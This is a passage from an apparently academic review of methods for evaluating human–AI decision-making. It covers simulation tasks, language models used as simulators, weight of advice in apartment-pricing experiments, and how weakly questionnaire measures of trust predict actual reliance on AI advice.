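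Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict it well, but they can make a decision without reading them. In a follow-up, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which may have forced them to pay attention. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the simulation task had. This fits their view, but the group was very small.

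Another difference between the two tasks was that people who predicted the AI saw the true fat content of each meal, while people who made the decision had to work it out. The first group could therefore have scored 75% by assuming that the AI was always right, but they averaged only 64%. They may have tried to predict its errors and done it badly, since they were about 40% accurate on cases with incorrect explanations. A task without the true answers might have predicted real decisions better.

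Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly identical designs and got the same main results, so the mismatch is probably not due to chance. They tested only one task with two kinds of explanation, so simulation may still predict how well people decide in other settings. Even so, the mismatch makes a simulation score a poor substitute for testing decisions directly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed simplified tasks for cases where experiments with real users are too difficult, but noted that it was still an open question which features a simplified task must share with the real one. The results from the meal task suggest that one such feature is whether people are free to ignore the AI.

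### What people learn from explanations

A simulation score also depends on the quality of the explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the accuracy of explanations between groups. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay highlighted the part that supposedly mattered. For one group it covered the right stretch exactly, and for the others it overlapped with that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%.

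Participants made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The overlay stayed on the screen during the test but didn't give away the output, because it showed where to look and not whether the line had a peak or a valley there. Guessing would have scored 50%.

| Overlap between the overlay and the right stretch | Average simulation accuracy |
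|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The AI followed the same rule in all four groups, so the differences reflect what people learned from the explanations. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain.

Few people in the first group scored near its average of 69%. Of its 51 members, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others did little better than guessing. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate explanations therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

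Only 12 of the 23 best predictors in the first group described the rule correctly. Nine described a different pattern, and two said there was none or mentioned only the overlay. Some may have learned to associate shapes with classes without noticing, and others may have struggled to put the rule into words. A high simulation score is therefore weak evidence that someone could explain the AI's behaviour to a colleague.

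Baer and colleagues chose abstract lines so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, which removes one source of the baseline problem. But the AI was always right, so learning to predict it was the same as learning to do the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether accurate explanations help people predict the AI's errors. It also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the poorer overlays were useless or misleading.

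Language models add a further difficulty because they can write explanations that sound convincing but don't reflect how they reached an answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations are useful anyway. They collected GPT-4's answers and explanations for yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight people saw a question and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

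After people read the model's explanations, their accuracy at predicting its output rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a gain this small could easily be chance. Their average confidence that they could predict the model rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants' comments suggest why. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, people relied on a detail that did not affect the model's next answer. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of an explanation that persuades people without helping them predict.

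A researcher could also get very different scores for the same model and the same explanations by changing the related questions. When Hong and Roth replaced a word such as "all" with "some", people correctly predicted 82% of the answers before seeing any explanation, which left little room for improvement. Many assumed that the model would repeat its original answer. When the new question contradicted an assumption in the original, accuracy was only 36% without explanations and 40% with them.

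### Language models as simulators

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use software to make the predictions. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to do this and checked whether they performed well with the same explanations that helped people. For forward simulation, it compared the algorithms' results with Hase and Bansal's results from people.

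More recently, researchers have used language models instead of people to make the predictions. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a task, examples of another model's predictions with or without explanations, and then new cases on which to predict that model's output. They ran 24,560 versions of this test with one simulator, GPT-4o-mini, for about $7. They presented the method as an approximation that could help researchers choose which human studies to run, not as a replacement for those studies.

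In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues reported in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the simulators can largely bypass the explanations. They repeated and extended the earlier work with four language models, several kinds of explanation, and tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the model being predicted was right in half of the cases.

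The simulators did well even when they saw only the task description and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations. On several data sets they predicted more than 70% of the outputs. Always giving the right answer would score 50%, so a score of 70% means that they also matched at least 40% of the other model's errors:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

They had no information about those errors. Presumably the same confusing cases, such as a biography that could belong to either a physician or a surgeon, misled both models. Balancing the test removes the advantage of knowing the right answer, but a predictor that makes similar mistakes to the AI still has an advantage.

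Adding explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four simulators. Telling the simulators to imitate the other model generally lowered their scores. The explanations made the clearest difference when the task was hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance in short texts. Poché and colleagues infer that the simulators mostly solved the task themselves, though they note that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused.

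One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that simulators have to learn from the examples what each label means. *ConSim* included tests with such labels. To check whether the remedy worked, Poché and colleagues wrote an explanation that only named the hidden class, in effect telling the simulator that "Class 1" meant "surgeon". This explanation beat every real explanation method they tried, even though it contained nothing about how the model reached its predictions. Once the simulator knew what the labels meant, it could go back to solving the task itself.

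Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors, using several simulators and choosing tasks that language models can't easily solve. They also recommend testing an explanation that reveals only the labels, to show how much of a score comes from this shortcut. Their simulators were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason step by step before answering. Larger models may use explanations better, but they may also be better at solving the task without them.

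It is also unclear how well a simulator stands in for a person. Hong and Roth also gave their prediction task to two language models. Across all the explanations and questions tested, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people on a smaller set. Hong and Roth also recorded how often the models made a guess at all, so some of the models' gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people answered, the language model and the person made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time.

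## Do simulation and weight of advice agree about the same model?

A loan officer who knows that a bank's model follows a bad rule can predict all its decisions and still give them no weight. To find out whether people who predict a model better also give its advice more weight, researchers have to study both with the same model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their four apartment experiments, which had 3,800 participants in total, and they registered their hypotheses before each one.

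They used two linear models, which multiply each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and add up the results. The simpler model used two facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model kept these numbers and added terms for six more facts, such as the maintenance fee. Both models explained 82% of the variation in sale prices. Some participants saw the model's numbers (a visible model), while others saw only which facts it used and what it predicted (a hidden model).

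All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched. Differences between the groups should therefore come from how the researchers presented the model, not from what it predicted.

### Easier to predict, but no more closely followed

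Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250, one of which had no model. The other four groups practised on ten apartments, learning the model's prediction and the sale price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

The table shows the averages for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve.

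| Model | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

People predicted the visible two-feature model's output much better than the other models' outputs, by about 0.9 standard deviations. They still did worse than they could have, since anyone who worked through the formula would have come within $50,000 of the rounded prediction.

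Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely. In the planned comparison between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, simulation error differed by $107,000, but deviation from the model's predictions differed by only $4,000 (p = 0.5), and in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that two groups are equal, but any effect on deviation was probably small here. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in deviation from roughly $10,000 closer to the model to $20,000 further away, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

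Experiment 2 repeated the study with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were nearly the same. Simulation error was $12,000 for the visible two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others. Deviation was about $14,000 for both models in the planned comparison (p = 0.63).

Simulation and deviation did agree about the visible eight-feature model, which did worst on both measures in each experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and suspect that so many numbers overwhelmed people. But the effects differed greatly in size. In Experiment 1, the largest difference between any two groups was $129,000 in simulation error, $20,000 in deviation and $16,000 in the error of the final price.

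Having a model mattered much more than how the researchers presented it. People without one were off by $331,000 on average, while the model was off by about $170,000.

### Weight of advice in Experiment 3

In Experiment 3, the researchers collected initial estimates from 999 participants so they could calculate weight of advice (WOA) as well as deviation. A fifth group saw predictions from the hidden eight-feature model labelled as a human expert's.

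| Advisor | WOA | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | 0.64 | $123,000 |
| Eight features, visible | 0.64 | $125,000 |
| Two features, hidden | 0.55 | $142,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | 0.60 | $131,000 |
| "Human expert" | 0.61 | $127,000 |

The planned comparison again found no significant difference, with a WOA of 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.205). This is weaker evidence of equality than the result for deviation, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.10, and 0.10 is as large as some effects that researchers in this field consider important.

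The planned comparison also leaves out much of the data. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared both visible models with both hidden ones, WOA was higher for the visible models (0.64 against about 0.58, p = 0.001). They report this comparison in an appendix and had not registered it as a hypothesis, so it deserves less confidence than a planned test with the same p-value. Still, given this result, it is too strong to say that presentation made no difference to WOA.

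Whether simulation and WOA agree therefore depends on which models we compare. Participants who could see the two-feature model's numbers simulated it better in Experiment 1 and had higher WOA in Experiment 3 (0.64 against 0.55). Those who could see the eight-feature model's numbers simulated it slightly worse but, if anything, had higher WOA.

The two visible models provide the best evidence that the measures can disagree. Simulation error was twice as large for the eight-feature model as for the two-feature one, but weight of advice was 0.64 for both.

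The effect of visible numbers on deviation also changed direction between experiments. People with visible models ended up about $12,000 further from the predictions than people with hidden models in Experiment 1, and about $12,000 closer in Experiment 3. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither comparison was planned, and each difference was only about 1% of the average price. They may be due to chance or to the procedure, since participants in Experiment 1 had practised with the model and seen some of its mistakes, while those in Experiment 3 had not.

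The "human expert" label made no detectable difference (p = 0.70), although Logg and colleagues had found a preference for algorithms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this is because their participants gained experience with the advice over twelve apartments. But participants didn't learn the sale prices as they went, so they could judge only whether the predictions seemed reasonable.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

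The last two apartments in each of the first three experiments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers invented the more extreme one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, so it had no sale price. The models priced it at $1.5 million because of its bathrooms, and the researchers were confident that this was far too high.

In Experiment 1, visible numbers made people less likely to notice the problem, the opposite of what the researchers expected. People with the visible two-feature model priced the apartment at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly what the model predicted, while people with the hidden two-feature model said $1.36 million. With eight features, the averages were $1.38 million for the visible model and $1.25 million for the hidden one. The overall effect of visible numbers was modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.003), but rose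 to about 0.3 in Experiment 2.

In Experiment 3, however, visible numbers made no detectable difference for this apartment (p = 0.85). The researchers suggested two explanations:

- **Attention.** The numbers in a visible model may distract people from the apartment itself. In Experiment 3, everyone had already priced the apartment without a model on the screen, so they had a better chance of noticing its odd layout.
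- **Anchoring.** People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen or given. In Experiments 1 and 2, people gave their final price with their guess about the model still on the screen. In Experiment 3, they saw their own initial estimate instead.

The anchoring explanation depends on what people guessed the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature model could work out that it would price the apartment very high. Those with a hidden model tended to assume it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low. If people stayed close to their guesses, those who saw the model would give higher final prices.

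Experiment 4 tested these ideas with 800 people in four groups of about 200. It used only the two-feature model, and nobody had to predict its output. Half the participants saw a red message above each unusual apartment, pointing out its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.1 million.

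| Model | Message | Average price, 726 sq ft | Average price, 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden | No | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible | Yes | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden | Yes | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with the visible model again stayed closer to its inflated prices, by about $110,000 for each apartment (roughly 0.35 standard deviations). With the message, this difference disappeared for the larger apartment and fell to $50,000 for the smaller one, where it was no longer significant (p = 0.10).

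This is good evidence that attention matters for the larger apartment, but weaker evidence for the smaller one. The reported figures suggest that the significant difference of $110,000 and the nonsignificant one of $50,000 don't differ significantly from each other. Besides directing attention to the unusual layout, the message told people to allow for it, so some may have lowered their prices simply because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

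The results give less support to anchoring. For the larger apartment, the difference between the visible and hidden two-feature models was $120,000 in Experiment 1, where people had to guess the model's prediction, and $110,000 in Experiment 4, where they didn't. Anchoring on those guesses can't be the main reason for the difference. If low guesses had held down the prices given by people with the hidden model, those prices should have been higher in Experiment 4, but they were $40,000 lower. This comparison is rough because participants in Experiment 4 also had half as many practice apartments.

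### When measuring trust changes behaviour

WOA requires an initial estimate, and one problem with collecting it is that the model may influence it. This happened in the pilot for Experiment 3, where people with the visible two-feature model gave initial estimates closer to its predictions (p < 0.001).

Weight of advice (WOA) can make people who have learned a lot from a model look as if they are ignoring it. Suppose a model prices an apartment at $1,200,000, and two people both settle on $1,100,000. One knows nothing about the formula and started at $800,000, so his WOA is 0.75. The other half-remembers the formula and started at $1,050,000, so her WOA is 0.33. She seems less influenced only because much of the model's influence on her came before her initial estimate.

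This could hide a real effect of presentation in the group average, or even reverse it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that learning the formula may be a benefit of simple, visible models. It is a problem only for experiments that treat the initial estimate as independent of the model.

Collecting all the initial estimates first solves this problem. Guo and colleagues, for example, had people price twelve houses unaided before revising any of their estimates with an AI's help. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses their data.

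Even then, giving an initial estimate may change how people use the advice. It makes them study the case and gives them a number of their own to stay close to. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend asking for people's own predictions first to help them notice unusual cases. If they are right, the first step of a WOA experiment also reduces overreliance.

The results may not apply to people who see an AI's output straight away. A doctor who opens a scan with the AI's diagnosis already on it may be worse at catching the AI's errors than someone in a WOA experiment, even if they trust the AI equally. Simulation tasks could also help people catch errors, since they make people think about the model before they decide.

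We don't know how large either effect is. Everyone in Experiment 3 gave initial estimates, everyone with a model in Experiments 1 and 2 predicted its output, and nobody in Experiment 4 did either. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how much practice people had. To isolate the effect of either question, researchers would have to put it to only a random half of the participants within one experiment.

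### Why the measures might disagree

Simulation and WOA may disagree because they measure different things. Someone who understands the two-feature model can easily predict its output, but she also knows that it ignores the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway, which gives her a reason to adjust its predictions. Another person may find a simple formula reassuring and follow it more closely. If both reactions are common, they could cancel out and leave the average deviation or WOA unchanged.

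Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and suggest that people might have viewed the simple model differently if they had known that the other six facts would barely improve its accuracy. The eight-feature model lowered its price estimate for each additional room, which corrected for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms but may have looked like a mistake. *(De)Noise* (2024), which used a linear model as the advisor in a similar apartment task, also found a negative weight for total rooms.

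The experiments can't show whether the people who best predicted the model's output also gave it the most weight. To keep Experiment 3 short, the researchers didn't ask its participants to predict the model's output, so nobody provided both a simulation score and a WOA. All the comparisons above between the two measures therefore use different groups of people.

Experiments 1 and 2 measured both simulation error and deviation for each participant, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can check whether the two are correlated. A correlation would be hard to interpret, though, because someone whose own prices happened to match the model's would have low simulation error and low deviation.

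### Do the results apply to other models?

All four experiments were short and used laypeople, linear models and apartments in one neighbourhood. The simulation result may depend heavily on the model having only two features. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people tried to predict models that classified text, including a linear one that gave each word a weight. During training, they could edit the examples and see how the predictions and explanations changed. Explanations still didn't help people predict the models' outputs on new examples, and people did only slightly better than guessing. Although the linear model was simple in form, it had more weights than anyone could keep in mind.

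The finding that people don't follow a model more closely when they can predict it better may also not generalise. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately gave their models the same predictions and nearly the same accuracy. In practice, a more complex model is often more accurate, and people may notice. It would then be harder to tell whether a difference in WOA came from the model's accuracy or from how easy it was to understand.

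Later studies offer little direct evidence, because they tend to pair simulation with something other than WOA. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) asked people to predict a car's next actions before and after an explanation, and gave them a questionnaire that included trust. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations of a model that identifies birds. It compared people's answers with the model's answer and the true one, and asked how confident they were. Confidence averaged 2.95 out of 4 when their answers were correct and 2.32 when they were wrong. These scores suggest that people had some sense of when they were right, but don't show whether the model would have changed their minds.

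A better test would randomly assign people to predict the model's output, give an initial estimate, do both or do neither, and then have everyone make the same final decisions. Comparing the groups' decisions would show how much each task changes behaviour. The group that did both would also provide a simulation score and a WOA for each person, which the apartment experiments lack.

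## Do people rely on the AI they say they trust?

The most direct way to find out whether people trust an AI is to ask them. Questionnaires are cheap to run and measure the attitude itself, which researchers can only infer from behaviour. But they can replace measures such as weight of advice (WOA) only if people who report more trust also rely on the AI more.

### How a trust questionnaire works

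Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) created the most cited trust questionnaire, according to Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023). They studied which words people connect with trust and distrust, grouped the words statistically and wrote twelve statements based on the groups. Seven express trust ("I am confident in the system") and five express distrust ("The system is deceptive"). People rate each statement from 1 to 7.

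Jian and colleagues thought of trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. To get a single score, a researcher subtracts each distrust rating from 8, so that a 6 becomes a 2, then averages all twelve ratings.

People with very different attitudes can get nearly the same trust score. Suppose one person finds the system capable but dangerous, so she gives every statement a 6. Once the distrust statements are reverse-scored, her score is 4.3. Another person has no strong feelings and gives the trust statements a 4 and the distrust statements a 3. His score is 4.4.

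Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested the questionnaire on AI systems in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) and recommended scoring trust and distrust separately. In their factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, the trust and distrust statements formed separate groups. As expected, people who saw a trustworthy AI also reported more trust and less distrust than people who saw an untrustworthy one.

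Some of this separation may come from the wording, since people who tend to agree with any statement score high on both. Scharowski and colleagues say their study can't settle how trust and distrust relate in theory.

The questionnaire's development also has weaknesses. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database at George Mason University point out that Jian and colleagues tested words but didn't report how they turned those words into the statements in the published questionnaire. It's unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

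A shorter alternative is the S-TIAS, a three-statement version that McGrath and colleagues developed for current AI systems. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, S-TIAS scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the scores predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Intending to rely on an AI is closer to behaviour than trust is, but it is still self-reported.

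### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. One kind of consistency is stability, meaning that people whose opinion hasn't changed get about the same score next week. Another is internal consistency, meaning that the statements agree with each other. Researchers usually report the second as Cronbach's alpha. If all the statements vary equally, then

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

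where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. With an average correlation of 0.4, alpha is 0.89 for twelve statements and 0.67 for three. For a single question the formula gives 0.4, which shows how much noise the other statements help to average out.

One objection to single questions such as "How much do you trust this system?" is that the answers are noisy. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, the published version of their validation study, Scharowski and colleagues (2025) also object that studies are hard to compare because researchers often write their own question, use it once and never test it. However, researchers can repeat a single question after every decision without exhausting participants.

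A high alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures trust. Answers to twelve statements about how attractive the interface is would probably also produce a high alpha. Validity depends partly on what the statements are about, and existing scales vary in this. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) used an eight-statement trust scale that includes "The outputs of the system are very predictable" and a statement that the system works quickly. The loan officer who has worked out her bank's bad rule would agree with both, even if she didn't trust the system.

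Researchers can also check a trust questionnaire's criterion validity, which is whether its scores predict something they ought to predict. Reliance is the obvious thing to test, though a weak link with reliance doesn't prove that the questionnaire is bad. If Lee and See are right that trust guides reliance without determining it, even a perfect questionnaire would predict reliance imperfectly.

### How strong is the link?

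Some researchers define trust as reliance, which makes it impossible by definition to trust an AI without relying on it. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Lai and Tan, who defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow a machine's prediction.

Kohn and colleagues' 2021 review catalogues measures of stated trust and of behaviour but doesn't combine studies into an overall correlation. Patton did so in 2023, using 14 articles that reported both a trust questionnaire and how often people used an automated system or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If we picked two people at random, the more trusting one would rely on the system more about 55% of the time, against 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated. *The relationship of trust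 and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of Patton's review, describes the average correlation as quite low.

This is the best estimate I know of, but it is rough. The individual correlations run from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest comes from an experiment with six people that also found −0.16 on another comparison. Small studies don't explain the low average, because weighting Patton's listed correlations by the number of participants gives about 0.16, although half of that weight comes from a single paper. A bigger worry than study size is that most of the research concerned older kinds of automation. The estimate also leaves out studies that measured both trust and reliance but didn't report a correlation.

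Recent studies have found stronger links. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with 224 dermatologists, stated trust explained 5.8% of the variation in WOA (a correlation of about 0.24). *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 between trust in an automated aid and compliance with it, in two groups totalling 42 people. I expect new studies to find a positive correlation, usually a modest one, but a large one wouldn't surprise me.

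These correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether one person's reliance changes when her trust changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people identify colours with an aid whose accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People's reliance rose and fell with the aid's accuracy, but their stated trust didn't differ between the two groups at any point.

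### Higher ratings, equal donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between ratings and behaviour in an experiment with 572 participants. Those making decisions entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest discussed it with no one. The researchers told everyone truthfully which kind of advisor they had.

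Afterwards, people rated whether their advisor had been honest, competent and loyal and had given its best answer. ChatGPT averaged 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisors 4.35, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

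When advisors named a figure, it averaged £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for people. Someone who fully followed either kind of advisor would have donated about the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show that the trust ratings were unrelated to how much people relied on the advice.

Even a large difference in reliance might not have shown up. Suppose two groups each planned to give £26 on average, and everyone was then advised to give £36. If one group gave the advice a weight of 0.25 and the other 0.5, their average donations would be £28.50 and £31. Those averages differ by only £2.50, while the 95% confidence interval for each group's average donation in the experiment was nearly £8 wide.

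The conversations also gave people little reason to change their minds. Maier and colleagues classified 87% of the ChatGPT advisors as affirming what the person was doing, against 47% of the human advisors. Hardly any advisors of either kind challenged the person. People may rate an advisor highly because it agrees with them, even though such advice can't change their minds.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, outside any conversation, it recommended giving the full £97 to charity all 20 times. A much better test would have both advisors stick to that recommendation. If people trusted ChatGPT more and acted on that trust, they should then give more after talking to it than after talking to the other advisor.

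Trustworthiness ratings correlated with how far people said the advice had changed their minds, at 0.17 for ChatGPT and 0.42 for human advisors. Both measures were self-reported, so we can't tell from them whether trust affected donations.

### A case where trust and reliance mostly agree

Giacchetta and colleagues asked 545 people either to classify emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or to identify the objects in blurry images. Some people chose when to get help from an AI, while an algorithm made that choice for others. Each person classified 20 items and could get help with up to either 6 or 14 of them.

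The researchers measured adherence, the share of AI-assisted cases in which the person's answer matched the AI's. For images, the AI suggested one or more categories, and choosing any of them counted as a match. At the end, people completed the eight-statement trust scale, with scores from 1 to 5.

| Task | Who chose when the AI helped | Most items with help | Adherence | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
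| Emails | Participant | 6 | 96% | 3.40 |
| Emails | Participant | 14 | 95% | 3.23 |
| Emails | Algorithm | 14 | 89% | 3.15 |
| Emails | Algorithm | 6 | 81% | 2.95 |
| Images | Participant | 14 | 94% | 3.12 |
| Images | Participant | 6 | 92% | 2.67 |
| Images | Algorithm | 14 | 92% | 3.14 |
| Images | Algorithm | 6 | 91% | 2.98 |

For emails, the groups rank in the same order on reported trust and on how often they followed the AI. People who received unrequested help followed the AI less and trusted it less, and both differences were statistically significant overall. For images, whether people requested help made no significant difference to either measure. People with the higher limit reported clearly more trust (3.13 against 2.83) but followed the AI about equally often. Adherence was above 90% in every image group, which left little room for extra trust to raise it.

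Giacchetta and colleagues describe trust and adherence as broadly consistent, which seems fair when comparing groups. They don't report whether individuals who trusted the AI more also followed it more. Two groups can differ on both measures even if the measures are unrelated within each group.

Trust may not have caused the difference in adherence either. People who ask for help are probably unsure of the answer, so they have less reason to reject the help they get. Like any agreement fraction, adherence also includes people who would have given the AI's answer without seeing it.

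### Trusting an AI without noticing its errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one picture and a description of a situation, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In most cases, the researchers had removed a step from the reasoning, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked separately whether the reasoning contained an error, how much participants agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

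Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82. People who reported an error tended to agree less (−0.29) and trust less (−0.45), but these correlations were much weaker.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

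When the reasoning was flawed, people who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Those who reported an error gave 1.99. Trust therefore fell mainly when people noticed the error, but they often failed to notice errors, especially missing steps. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors (41% of cases, compared with 47% for a neutral tone), but average trust was 2.70 for both tones.

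Park and colleagues treat agreement with the AI as a behavioural measure, and it correlates with stated trust at 0.82. I don't think this is strong evidence that stated trust predicts reliance. Participants rated trust and agreement on seven-point scales, one straight after the other, about the same case. They gave no initial judgement, so someone who already thought the behaviour was wrong would agree with an AI that condemned it without relying on the AI. The study is better evidence that people trust an AI that shares their opinion.

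Asking about errors first may also have made people more suspicious, so the ratings could understate how much people trust the AI in ordinary use.

### Why stated trust and reliance diverge

**Noisy measures.** Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of reliance score)

Measurement noise probably explains part of the weak link between stated trust and reliance, but not most of it. Suppose a trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a measure of reliance based on a few decisions has a reliability of 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of 0.22. For the true correlation to be 0.6, the reliance measure would need a reliability of about 0.07, which would make it almost pure noise.

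A questionnaire usually asks about the system as a whole, but people decide whether to follow it one case at a time. Someone who rates her trust in an AI at 5 out of 7 may accept its advice on ordinary apartments and reject it on a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, a difference that her single rating can't explain.

Questions about people's general tendency to trust are even less specific to the decision to rely on an AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which this tendency didn't predict reliance. Its own design is more promising because it compares people's trust after one problem with whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next.

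Whether people rely on an AI can depend on their confidence in their own answers as well as their trust in the AI. Suppose one person thinks an AI is right 80% of the time and that she is right 90% of the time. Another thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and that he is right 60% of the time. If each follows the source they think is more accurate, he will rely on the AI and she won't, although she trusts it more.

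Patton's own experiments support this explanation. In a warehouse management task and another in which people looked for hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust in it was higher relative to their self-confidence. WOA depends on self-confidence in the same way.

**Incentives.** People's trust ratings could be more generous than their behaviour because a high rating costs them nothing, whereas following bad advice can cost them money. There is little evidence for this. Maier and colleagues used real money and found no effect on donations, but that could be because their advisors gave similar recommendations. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, paying people for correct answers made no detectable difference to switching.

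Of these explanations, I find self-confidence and the mismatch between general questions and particular cases the most convincing. Both would produce a weak correlation even if everyone answered honestly and the questionnaire had no noise. Researchers could test them by asking people, before each decision, to estimate the chance that the AI is right and the chance that they are. If the gap between those estimates predicts switching much better than a general trust score does, the general score was measuring the wrong thing.

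### Which measure to use

A questionnaire is the right choice when the attitude itself matters, for example when a hospital wants to know whether its doctors feel comfortable with a new diagnostic tool. It can also measure trust in people who aren't free to act on it. Separate trust and distrust scores are better than one total, because the hospital needs to respond differently to a doctor who finds the tool useful but worrying than to one who has no opinion.

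The questions should also name what people should judge. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with an adviser. Most also had an AI that could catch the adviser's mistakes. The researchers asked how much people trusted the adviser, the AI and the two as a team. Mistakes reduced trust in the adviser, but people didn't trust the AI more for correcting them, a difference that a single question about "the service" would not have shown.

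Repeating the same single question works well for studying how trust changes from one decision to the next, but it is a poor basis for comparing two people who each answered once.

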